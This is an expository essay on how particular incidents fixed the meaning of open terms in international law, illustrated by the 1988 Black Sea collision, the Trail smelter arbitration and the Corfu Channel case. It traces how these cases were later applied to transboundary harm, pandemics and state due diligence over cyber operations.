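# How single incidents fix the meaning of international rules on new technologies

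## How an incident can settle what a rule means

International law governs new technologies largely through undefined words. Whether a state has broken a rule may depend on whether it caused "harm" to a neighbour, acted "knowingly" or resorted to the "use of force", which can be hard to judge when the facts concern a smelter, a satellite or malicious code. Such a word is an open term, meaning a part of a legal rule whose application to new facts remains unsettled. Sometimes one event and the reactions of governments, courts and drafters give an open term a working meaning that lasts for decades. The event and the reactions together are an incident, and their lasting effect on how people understand the term is anchoring. The subject is newly relevant because proposals for international prohibitions on artificial intelligence rely on words that are just as open.

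A collision in the Black Sea is a small example. "Innocent passage" is the right of a foreign ship to cross another state's territorial sea, the belt of sea along its coast. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, passage is innocent as long as it does not prejudice the peace, good order or security of the coastal state. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how far that state could keep warships out. Soviet rules of 1983 let foreign warships through only on certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. On 12 February 1988, the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed through Soviet waters off Crimea to contest the restriction (Aceves, *Diplomacy at Sea*, 1993). Two Soviet frigates warned them by radio and then steered into them, doing minor damage.

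Nineteen months later the two governments signed an agreed reading of the law, the *1989 USA-USSR Joint Statement on the Uniform Interpretation of Rules*. Under it, all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. The Soviet Union amended its regulations to match. The State Department then told American embassies that the United States no longer had any reason to send warships through Soviet waters to assert this right.

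### Treaties, custom and the missing court

International law has no legislature. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten and binds states generally. The International Law Commission is the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. Under its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), identifying a rule of custom requires finding a general practice that states accept as law. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*. Without it, a practice is only a habit, like the salutes navies exchange at sea, which nobody thinks the law requires.

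The Black Sea voyages show why the distinction matters. A warship crossing foreign waters does not by itself show what the law allows, since the captain may have had permission. The United States therefore made such transits under a declared Freedom of Navigation programme, which the Carter administration formally established in 1979 after diplomatic protests had seemed to achieve little. The legal reasoning, set out in a naval memorandum that year, was that if the United States did not object to excessive claims over the sea, its inaction would imply consent. This kind of consent is called acquiescence and has its own detailed rules.

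Treaty and custom also overlap. In 1989 the 1982 Convention was not yet in force, and the United States had not joined it. The two governments could still rely on it, because they agreed that its provisions on traditional uses of the oceans "generally constitute international law and practice".

Drafters leave terms open partly because they have no choice. Governments can often agree on a phrase only because each reads its own position into it, and no delegate can foresee every future ship or sensor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists activities that make a passage non-innocent, such as collecting information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence. The list ends with "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage", so whoever first faces a hard case has to decide whether that phrase covers it.

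Some of the openness is accidental. In English, Article 22 lets a coastal state confine ships to sea lanes where necessary "having regard to the safety of navigation". The Russian text is also authentic, but the State Department found its wording closer to "in the event of necessity and with regard to the safety of navigation", according to Aceves. Under that wording, a state might cite some other necessity, such as national security.

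No international court can settle such a point for everyone, as a high court eventually would within a country. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, hears a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, and under Article 59 of its Statute a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case. Article 38(1)(d) makes judicial decisions a "subsidiary means" of determining the law, so a judgment is evidence of a rule but does not create one. *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), by a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, restates that decisions are not binding precedent unless a specific instrument or rule makes them so.

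This formal position understates what judgments do. Under the same draft, courts may follow earlier decisions on the same or similar issues. The draft also lists what gives a decision weight, including the quality of its reasoning, its reception by states and its place in a run of concurring decisions. In 2024 one member reminded the International Law Commission that the ICJ and its predecessor had both repeatedly stressed the value of consistency. People interpreting an open term mostly need to know its contours, and the Commission's own rapporteur on the subject, while insisting that judgments are not a source of law, had written that a judge "could help to shape the contours of a rule".

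Most disputes never reach a judge, so some other reaction to the incident often settles what the rule means. When a court does hear a dispute, it can set a general standard while deciding that one case. Two governments can exchange letters in which one proposes a test and the other accepts it. A settlement can serve as a precedent of sorts. The Soviet Union paid three million dollars over its fallen satellite Cosmos 954, in what *After the Fall* (1982) describes as the first claim by one state against another for damage from a falling space object. Silence can count as consent when the circumstances called for a protest. States can also write a treaty after a disaster. The 1925 protocol against gas warfare followed a war in which the German army released 168 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres on one day in 1915, and *Anti-satellite Weapons and International Law* offers this sequence as proof of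 how quickly a weapons ban can arise. A profession can condemn one of its members so widely that the act becomes the standard example of what the rule forbids. Governments can also publicly name the state behind an attack and choose whether to use the legal terms that would classify it.

### Reading the law from incidents

W. Michael Reisman of Yale Law School argued in a 1984 article, and then with Andrew Willard in the book *International Incidents* (1988), that many standards of acceptable conduct between states come far less from treaties and judgments than from what states accept in actual conflicts. On this view, anyone who wants to know what states expect of one another should study incidents first and texts second. The book covers eight incidents, none of which ended in a judgment by an international court. They include Cosmos 954, the Soviet downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007,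 the Argentine invasion of the Falklands and the incursions of foreign submarines into Swedish waters.

The method rests on a distinction Reisman had drawn earlier between a "myth system", the law as a community officially presents it, and an "operational code", the rules that its effective decision-makers actually follow. Wiessner (2009), in *Law as a Means to a Public Order of Human Dignity*, explains how incident studies help identify the operational code. When a state takes a significant action and offers a justification for it, other states signal approval or disapproval of that justification, and their signals help show what custom contains.

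The investigator establishes what happened and what each side claimed the law allowed, then traces who protested, who supported the action, who let it pass, and how the dispute ended. The investigator infers from these reactions what states will expect next time, and compares that with the official rule. In the Black Sea case, the claims would be the American right of passage and the Soviet power to restrict it, and the outcome would be the 1989 text.

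The idea had a mixed reception. Richard Falk and Derek Bowett responded in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 1987, and Bowett asked in his title whether incidents were a "new genre or new delusion". Klabbers's *Whatever Happened to Gramsci?* (2015), a sceptical article about new approaches to international law, found only "faint echoes" of the genre left. Fashion may explain some of that decline, but the method also has weaknesses.

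One weakness is the choice of cases. The papers came out of a single Yale seminar in the spring of 1984, and the incidents all date from the few years before it. Scholars are drawn to dramatic events and rarely study those that changed nothing. In March 1986, the two American ships in the 1988 Black Sea incident had already made much the same voyage, coming within six miles of the Soviet coast and staying for about two hours. The Soviet Union protested and kept its rules. A study that began in 1988 would find an incident that changed the law but miss a very similar one that did not, at least not by itself. Defenders can fairly answer that court judgments are a skewed sample too, since states choose which disputes to litigate. They can add that the book's publisher described it as a first, experimental effort. More cases would help, provided that they include incidents that changed nothing.

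Powerful states pose a harder problem, because their reactions usually decide how an incident ends. Boyle (1989), reviewing the book, quoted the Athenians in Thucydides, who said that right is in question only between equals in power. Critics have also accused the New Haven School, the Yale tradition to which Reisman belongs, of giving legal cover to American policy in the Cold War. Wiessner calls this a caricature and points to Reisman's support for the Ibos who tried to secede from Nigeria, his campaign against bribery and his plea for an absolute ban on torture.

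That record answers the charge of partisanship reasonably well, but the structural difficulty would remain even if every investigator were impartial. The better reply is that one can describe the operational code without endorsing it, and that a lawyer who ignores how strong states behave will give bad advice. But custom requires a general practice, so two superpowers can settle what a term means between themselves without necessarily settling it for other states, such as Bulgaria.

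Bulgaria also illustrates the objection that the method confuses what states tolerate with what they regard as lawful. Like the Soviet Union, it required foreign warships to give notice. When American planners reviewed possible Black Sea operations in 1982, Rear Admiral S. H. Packer advised against challenging Bulgaria alone. He argued that challenging only the weaker state would suggest that the navy was afraid of the stronger one and might look like acquiescence in the Soviet claim. An observer who saw only that no American warship contested the Bulgarian rule could easily have concluded that Washington accepted it, but Washington held back for tactical reasons.

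The reply is that a careful incident study examines both what states do and the reasons they give, which is the old requirement of *opinio juris* in another form. This works only when states give their reasons publicly. Packer's reasons were internal to the navy, so outsiders would have had to guess them.

The facts of an incident can also be hard to establish. Nafziger examines incidents that served as pretexts for war, including the clashes on the German-Polish border in 1939 and the Gulf of Tonkin affair of 1964. The Black Sea incident was a milder case. Unnamed Pentagon officials said that one purpose of the 1988 voyage was to collect intelligence on Soviet defences, but the American government denied this. If the officials were right, the passage was arguably not innocent. When a senator asked whether innocent passage could include gathering intelligence, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci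 replied that they had better ask the lawyers.

### Five tests for anchoring

We can use five tests to check the claim that a famous event "created" a rule, which is otherwise easy to make. The Black Sea collision passes some of them better than others.

1. **The term was open before the incident.** Otherwise the incident only applied a settled rule. Here the Soviet and American positions conflicted and the Russian and English treaty texts diverged. In March 1988 a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, *Innocent passage in the Black Sea?*, still found a "serious question" whether such a voyage qualified as innocent under the general law before the 1982 Convention.

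2. **Drafters or judges cited the incident.** This is the best direct evidence of cause, and here it is thin. The joint statement does not mention the collision and dates the talks from 1986, two years before it. The State Department maintained that the Soviets made a serious effort only after the 1988 operation, but the department had a stake in showing that the programme worked. Superpower relations were also improving at the time, which might have produced an agreement anyway.

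3. **The wording follows the facts.** An influence that drafters never acknowledge may still leave traces in the text, and this is the collision's strongest showing. The United States and Soviet Union agreed that where a coastal state has prescribed no sea lanes, ships "nevertheless enjoy the right of innocent passage", which describes the Black Sea exactly. A state that doubts a ship's innocence must explain why and give it a chance to respond. If a warship breaks the rules and ignores a request to correct its conduct, the state may require it to leave. The text nowhere mentions ramming as a remedy. The same wording would also fit the 1986 voyage, though, so a match with the facts cannot always single out one event.

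4. **Later cases reuse the wording.** Reuse separates a lasting meaning from the end of one quarrel. Ukraine has since filed the 1989 joint statement among its legal authorities in an arbitration. That is some evidence of reuse, but a party's citation counts for much less than a tribunal's adoption of the words.

5. **States and lawyers dropped the rival readings.** The Soviet Union did drop its demand for prior authorisation. Other disagreements survived. Paragraph 3 of the agreed text calls the Convention's list of non-innocent activities "exhaustive", yet an encyclopedia entry, *Innocent Passage*, reads the catch-all at the end of that list as a sign that it is not.

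On this evidence, the collision probably helped settle what "innocent passage" meant for Washington and Moscow. The 1989 text is good evidence of what the two largest navies of the day thought the law was, but other states remained free to disagree.

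## The Trail smelter and the threshold for cross-border harm

In 1941 three arbitrators ended a long dispute between the United States and Canada over sulphur fumes. Their decision, like the Black Sea text of 1989, bound only two governments, but one sentence of it became the usual starting point for the no-harm rule, under which a state must not let activities on its territory damage other states. The rule leaves open what counts as "harm". Almost anything a country does affects its neighbours a little, so the rule needs a threshold between effects a neighbour has to tolerate and effects it can object to. The arbitrators set a high threshold and wrote only about fumes. Later lawyers applied the rule without most of these limits.

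### From the farms to the tribunal

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stands in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the border. In 1925 and 1927 its Canadian owner built two 409-foot stacks and expanded lead and zinc production. Sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930, according to the tribunal's history of the dispute in UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), the UN's printing of both awards. The wind carried the gas down the valley into Stevens County, Washington, where farmers grew mainly alfalfa on dry, sandy soil.

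J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid several farmers. Owen Temby and Don Munton recount in a chapter of Macfarlane and Clamen's *The First Century of the International Joint Commission* (2020) that the company also considered buying the affected land, as it had in Canada, but Washington State's laws on foreign ownership prevented this. In 1928 the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without the written consent of most of its board, and the private settlements stopped.

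That August the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing US-Canadian body under a 1909 treaty. In February 1931 its commissioners reported unanimously that $350,000 would cover all damage up to the start of 1932. The farmers had been demanding $750,000. The commissioners also wanted the smelter to cut its fumes enough to prevent damage in the United States, but they defined "damage" as whatever the two governments considered "appreciable" and excluded occasional harm from unusual weather. The American government rejected that definition and maintained that it had grounds for complaint as long as the fumes caused injury, whatever equipment the company installed.

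Under a Convention signed on 15 April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and the two governments set up a tribunal with an American member, a Canadian member and a Belgian chairman. The tribunal had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage since 1932, what Canada owed for it, how far the smelter must refrain from causing damage in future, and what controls it needed. The Convention required the arbitrators to apply American law on similar questions as well as international law. Canada had written in 1934 that it would be "entirely satisfied" with the principles American courts applied.

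In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, with $16,000 for timberland and the rest for farmland and other land. The arbitrators rejected claims for livestock and for property in the nearby town of Northport. They also refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, a loss they considered "too indirect, remote, and uncertain" to appraise. They thought they knew too little about the valley's air to set permanent controls, so they ordered a trial period in which two scientists tracked the gas with balloons and aircraft.

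The final decision came on 11 March 1941. The tribunal found no proven damage after October 1937 and awarded no more money, but it made emission controls permanent. The hourly limit varied with the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. In the growing season, for instance, if a recorder six miles below the smelter showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods and the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or shut down completely when turbulence was bad. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide. The tribunal also provided for compensation if damage occurred even though the smelter had complied with the controls, once the governments had arranged how to handle claims.

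### The sentence of 1941

The tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes "injury by fumes" in another state's territory or to people or property there. It limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" in which "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The word "fumes" came from the Convention, whose preamble mentions no other kind of damage. The United States had also complained about slag in the Columbia River but offered no usable evidence, and Canada argued that slag was outside the Convention. The tribunal left that point open in 1938, but in 1941 it read "damage" throughout the Convention as damage by fumes in Washington State. The word therefore reflects what the two governments had asked about. The arbitrators relied heavily on cases about sewage and gave no reason for treating smoke differently.

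The Trail tribunal relied on cases from the US Supreme Court, which hears disputes between American states, because it knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), the Court refused to stop Illinois from polluting a river that flowed into the Mississippi. It required a case "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and noted that Missouri did the same thing. The tribunal's standard of "clear and convincing evidence" comes from *New York v. New Jersey* (1921), which New York lost because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether a planned sewage scheme would foul New York Bay. The closest case on the facts was *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), about smelter fumes that crossed a state line. The Court accepted that Georgia could insist on clean air, but its eventual order against one of the two companies only had to "diminish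 materially" the probability of damage.

In the water cases, judges used the high threshold to decide when to exercise an exceptional power to restrain one state at the request of another. The arbitrators thought they should be equally cautious in using their own powers. But their sentence made the threshold part of a rule about what a state may do to its neighbours, and they did not explain the change.

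The general rule that lawyers quote from the arbitrators' decision sets a higher threshold for claimants than the order the United States obtained. That order required the smelter to refrain from causing "any damage through fumes" for which American courts would compensate one private individual in a suit against another. The Supreme Court had said in 1921 that a private litigant carries a much lighter burden than a state suing another state.

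Canada never disputed much of what people now cite the case for. It had paid the $350,000 before the tribunal first met and had agreed to carry out whatever the tribunal decided. It did not question the principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. The arbitrators said the real difficulty was deciding what counts as an "injurious act", which confirms that the term's meaning was unsettled. In 1938 they found it unnecessary to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty independently of the Convention. In 1941 they held that Canada was responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct, but Canada had not seriously argued otherwise.

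### How the limits fell away

The limit to "fumes" was the first part of the Trail rule to be dropped. In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm adopted a declaration on the human environment. Under its Principle 21, states may exploit their own resources but must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control "do not cause damage to the environment of other States". The principle also protects areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas, which a claim about injury to national territory would not cover. It sets no standard of proof and does not require the damage to be serious, so on a literal reading any environmental damage would count.

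The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) restored a threshold at a lower level, covering activities that risk causing "significant" harm to persons, property or the environment in another state. The Commission's commentary cited the "serious consequence" of the Trail award as an earlier threshold. Significant harm, it explained, must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The Commission conceded that "significant" is ambiguous and that its application depends on the circumstances and the period. A loss that nobody considers significant today might become so as scientific knowledge improves.

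The larger change is that the 2001 articles apply once there is a risk of harm, whereas the 1941 sentence concerns injury that has already happened. The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, the latter being typical of the most dangerous industries. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. Where it exists, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must make reasonable efforts but does not guarantee the result. The Commission's example is the Sandoz company's pollution of the Rhine in 1986, after which Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

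The 2001 articles did keep one feature of the smelter case, in that they apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary policy and the like. The articles cover a stockpile of weapons because it might explode, but not because someone might fire the weapons. This limit could matter a good deal for software.

The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, as the International Law Commission's former rapporteur recalls in Pemmaraju (2023), *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission's own record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, still listed no treaty based on them in July 2015. The threshold spread anyway, and the Commission used "significant" again in its later work on liability. The ICJ adopted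 the same word in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a case between Argentina and Uruguay about their shared river, when it held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause "significant damage" to another state's environment.

Climate change then raised the question of how far the rule had moved from its origins. In the proceedings that led to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025, most participants argued that the duty to prevent significant harm applied. The Court recorded that others disagreed, arguing that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm and that climate change is a different kind of process because it is cumulative and global. The objectors were in effect treating something like the Trail smelter, where fumes from one plant crossed one border and damaged identifiable farms, as the paradigm case, the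 example people have in mind when they apply a term.

The Court rejected that limit. Hausfeld's law firm summary, *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, explains that the customary duty also protects the climate system and that the climate treaties do not displace it. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* says that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, and IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* reports that states that fail to meet it can be legally responsible. However, advisory opinions are not binding, and the judges did not decide whether any particular state had broken the rule.

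The smelter's contribution to this development is less clear. The Commission cited the Trail award for both the principle of prevention and the idea of a threshold. When the ICJ discussed the origin of the duty in its climate opinion, it pointed to its own *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, which concerned mines and what a state knew of them. There is therefore strong evidence that Trail shaped the Commission's text, but weaker evidence that it shaped the Court's opinion.

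It is also unsettled whether a state breaks the rule if it neglects its duty of care but no significant harm follows. Under the sentence from the 1941 award it plainly does not, since there is no injury. But it becomes harder to insist on damage as the rule focuses more on risk. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* describes the question as particularly contentious even after the ICJ had considered due diligence in the disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

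### Does one arbitration deserve this weight?

Alfred Rubin wrote in 1971 that every discussion of international pollution law "starts, and must end," with a mention of the Trail smelter. Sophie Capicchiano Young, by contrast, considers the case's value as precedent "somewhat inflated" and doubts that it suits events outside its subject matter, especially the spread of disease. Miller, in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), quotes this criticism to answer it. He also quotes Rebecca Bratspies, who argues that the tribunal never decided that Canada was responsible for the smelter. That reading of the 1941 text is hard to sustain, because the arbitrators explicitly said that Canada was responsible. A better criticism is that Canada had given them no reason to doubt its responsibility.

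The historians Temby and Munton point out that the joint commission, not the tribunal, first found the smelter at fault and set the larger sum in compensation. They see the 1935 agreement as the key to the settlement and the tribunal's part as secondary. Their view changes the history of the dispute more than the law, since the joint commission laid down no general rule for other states to borrow.

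Miller replies that the award was never the source of the no-harm rule, which binds states as custom. On this view, the award's influence lies in the many later texts that built on it. That seems right, but it makes the rule harder to extend. If the rule's authority comes from the later texts, so does its content, and a lawyer cannot rely on the 1941 sentence for anything broader than those texts contain. Miller also argues that a dead precedent would not attract so much debate, but this argument is weaker because lawyers debate bad precedents too.

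### Would a pandemic qualify?

Miller wants to apply the rule to COVID-19, which by his figures had caused more than 600 million confirmed cases and perhaps 20 million deaths. He argues that regulatory failure in China, if it caused the pandemic, might have violated the rule, though he does not try to prove that it did. Because the origin of the virus is disputed, an invented case is easier to work with. Suppose a virus escapes from a licensed laboratory in one state and travellers carry it to another, where many people die.

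The claim fails under the original formula, which covers only injury "by fumes". Miller avoids this problem by replacing those words with an ellipsis when quoting the sentence. The claim then looks much stronger, because mass death is obviously of serious consequence and the first state permitted the use of its territory by licensing the laboratory. The second state would still need clear and convincing evidence that the virus came from that laboratory, and would have to separate the resulting deaths from those caused by its own poor response. Many of its economic losses would also face the objection that defeated the shopkeepers of Stevens County. But under this wording, the first state's liability does not depend on whether it had been careful.

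The 2001 articles cover the laboratory as they are written. Handling dangerous viruses has physical consequences, and a small chance of a disastrous escape is a risk the articles include. The harm is far above the "significant" threshold. The articles set no special standard of proof, and the duty applies before anyone falls ill. Under these rules, the claim depends on whether the first state was diligent. It would not be in breach if it had inspected the laboratory properly and enforced sound safety rules, however many people died, but it probably would be if it had ignored warnings.

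So the literal 1941 formula excludes the case, the shortened version could hold even a careful state responsible, and the 2001 version holds only a careless state responsible. The versions differ even more if the virus came from a wild animal and the government's failing was to conceal the outbreak. The shortened version might cover this, if concealment counts as permitting a harmful use of territory. The 2001 articles fit it badly because they regulate hazardous activities, and concealing a natural outbreak is not obviously one of them.

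## The Corfu Channel and what a state must know

Canada could hardly have denied knowing about the smelter at Trail. But governments often say they did not know what someone was doing on their territory, and then their duty to prevent harm depends on what they knew or should have known. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the ICJ decided in 1949 and which concerned a minefield off the Albanian coast. Many governments now apply a phrase from the judgment to computer networks.

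### The mining and the two judgments

The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the Albanian coast. On 15 May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there for twelve minutes and missed. Britain claimed a right of innocent passage, while Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission. In September the Admiralty told its Mediterranean commander that the government wanted to know whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves". On 22 October the commander sent two cruisers and two destroyers through the strait with their crews at action stations.

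Shortly before three in the afternoon, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine outside the Bay of Saranda. The *Volage* took it in tow and struck another mine. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* records Britain's count of 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks after the explosions, over Albania's objections, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of a German type in the same channel. The navy had swept that channel in 1944, then checked it again in early 1945 and found nothing. By the end of the hearings, both sides agreed that someone had laid the mines recently.

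The judges held Albania responsible for the explosions by eleven votes to five. They found by fourteen to two that the October voyage had not violated Albanian sovereignty. Warships have a right of innocent passage in peacetime through straits that connect two parts of the high seas and serve international navigation. The November sweep did violate Albanian sovereignty. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. The Court refused to recognise a right to gather evidence this way, which in practice only the most powerful states could use, but it still relied on the mines to work out what had hit the destroyers.

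The Court awarded Britain £843,947 that December, by twelve votes to two, in a separate judgment on compensation, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). The award was made up of £700,087 for the *Saumarez*, which was a total loss, £93,812 for the *Volage*, and £50,048 for pensions and other costs of the deaths and injuries. Two Dutch naval experts had valued the loss of the *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the Court could not award more than Britain had claimed. Albania stayed away from the hearing and denied that the Court had the power to fix a sum.

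### How the Court established what Albania knew

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. The British argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified for Britain that he had seen the ships loading mines. The Court found that this evidence fell short of the certainty it required for a charge of "such exceptional gravity". Britain was left with its fallback argument that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

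The judges first said that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But other states may ask for an explanation, and the state cannot simply reply that it did not know. Up to a point, it may have to show how it used the means it had to find out.

A state's exclusive control over its territory affects how a victim can prove its case, because a foreign government often cannot obtain direct proof. The Court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", but the inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

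*Corfu Channel Case*, a journal comment on the judgment, explains that the Court could have taken a simpler approach and presumed that a state knows what happens in its waters. Albania would then have had to prove that it was not negligent. The judges instead examined the evidence of what Albania knew.

Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since May. The officer in temporary command of the coastal defences just before the explosions testified that look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the November sweep, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, although laying mines there without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania opened no inquiry.

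The rest of the evidence concerned what the look-outs could have seen. Court-appointed experts estimated that the minelayers spent two to two and a half hours in the area. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested visibility with a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long. From St George's Monastery, where Albania had a look-out post, observers heard the ship's engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship at up to about 1,900. The experts concluded that the coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if they kept a normal watch with binoculars in normal weather. The Court then found that the operation could not have happened without the Albanian government knowing.

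Judge Zoričić was not convinced. The Court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather that day, so it could not tell whether the experts' conditions had been met. He noted that the only post from which lookouts would certainly have seen the minelaying was one at Denta Point, and nobody had proved that the post existed. He also thought it difficult to infer anything from the conduct of a new government with no diplomatic experience.

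These are substantial objections to a finding that is supposed to leave no reasonable doubt. The majority's best answer is that the two kinds of evidence support each other. Bad weather could explain why the look-outs missed the minelayers, but not why Albania showed so little interest in who had mined its waters.

### The duty, and what "knowingly" left open

The Court held that once Albania knew of the minefield, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The 1907 Hague Convention on mines applied only in wartime, so the judges relied on three broader principles: "elementary considerations of humanity", free navigation at sea, and each state's duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights. Governments now quote the third principle in debates about cyber operations.

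Albania's obligations depended on the time available. If the minelayers had come at the last possible moment, the night before the explosions, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible. But a look-out had reported the British ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion. The Albanian authorities could have warned the ships, but they attempted nothing.

Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the minelaying in time to warn the ships. Albania, like Canada in the Trail Smelter case, lost after already accepting much of the principle for which lawyers now cite its case. The parties disputed whether Albania knew, so the judges had little reason to define how far "knowingly" extends.

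The Court did not settle whether constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known whether or not it did, is enough to make the state responsible. If Albania had proved that its look-outs were asleep, it would not have been responsible under a rule that requires actual knowledge. It probably would have been responsible if constructive knowledge were enough, because a government with posts above a narrow strait should notice ships laying mines in it. The Court did not have to choose between these rules because it used circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania actually knew, not that it should have known.

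The wording of the judgment supports both readings. "Knowingly" suggests actual knowledge. But the judges also said that control of territory does not by itself show that a state "ought to have known", and they would have had little reason to add this if only actual knowledge counted.

Alvarez (1949), a member of the majority, wanted a stricter rule. In *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez*, he argued that a state is considered to have known, or to have had a duty to know, of harmful acts wherever it has local authorities. A state that claimed ignorance would have to prove it. This would reverse the burden of proof, which the Court had refused to do on the basis of control alone. Alvarez accepted that the necessary vigilance depends on a state's means, and observed that the United States and many Latin American countries could not effectively watch their entire coasts.

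The Court also left open whether a state has to keep watch at all. Albania watched the strait for its own reasons, and the judges used this as evidence against it without asking whether the law required Albania to watch. On the narrowest reading, Albania would have been in a better legal position with no look-outs, so the rule could reward governments that choose not to look. Judge Winiarski stated a principle in his dissent that would reduce this incentive. He wrote that a state is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to prevent an unlawful act or to detect and punish those who committed it. This principle is also open to interpretation, because it does not define which steps are necessary.

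### From the strait to computer networks

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts wrote that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The experts kept "knowingly" but replaced the Court's "obligation" with "should", and the sentence became one of the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace. Whether states also have a binding duty has been disputed ever since. *Due diligence*, a page from NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), collects governments' statements on the question.

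The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by an international group of legal experts, treats the duty as binding. Its Rule 6 applies due diligence to cyber operations. Under Rule 7, a state must take all feasible measures to end operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for that state. The experts added a threshold of harm, as later lawyers did with the smelter. They did not think the rule required states to prevent such operations. The manual is not a treaty, so its effect depends on whether states agree with it.

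Several states and the African Union accept constructive knowledge, which covers what a state should have known as well as what it knew. The African Union's 2024 common position applies to acts that a state "knows or should have known" about. It also quotes the Court's warning that control of territory does not prove knowledge, and it makes whether a state should have known depend on that state's information, technical capabilities and money. Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Switzerland also include what a state should know. Norway considers a state more likely to be at fault for missing publicly known, easily detected malware than for missing something sophisticated and new.

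Ireland is more cautious. In 2023 it accepted that constructive knowledge can be enough if it "can be ascertained to an appropriate level", but added that states had no shared understanding of when it is enough or what standard applies.

In the CCDCOE's collection, the clearest opponents of a binding cyber rule are Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Israel argued in 2020 that states had cooperated only voluntarily, not because they thought the law required it. The British government said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule, although Britain had won the Corfu Channel case, from which the rule's supporters take their wording. The United States said the same year that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed for a general obligation.

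Other governments are harder to classify. Canada said in 2022 that it was still studying the matter. New Zealand was unconvinced in 2020 and wanted any binding rule to require actual knowledge. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* reports that New Zealand has since updated its position, so the 2020 statement may no longer represent its view.

Much of the disagreement between these positions disappears in practice once the victim complains. The United States doubts that there is a general obligation, but holds that a state "must take reasonable steps" when notified of harmful activity from its territory. Japan accepts the obligation and gives a credible warning from another state as an example of what triggers it. A warning largely removes the problem of proving that the state knew. The governments still disagree about what a state owes before anyone warns it, and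 about whether a failure to respond is a breach of law or only bad behaviour.

The UN discussions have not settled either point. Digital Watch reported that before the last temporary working group finished in July 2025, some delegations complained that its text did not adequately reflect due diligence. *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* explains that the group passed the debate on international law to a permanent successor. That successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

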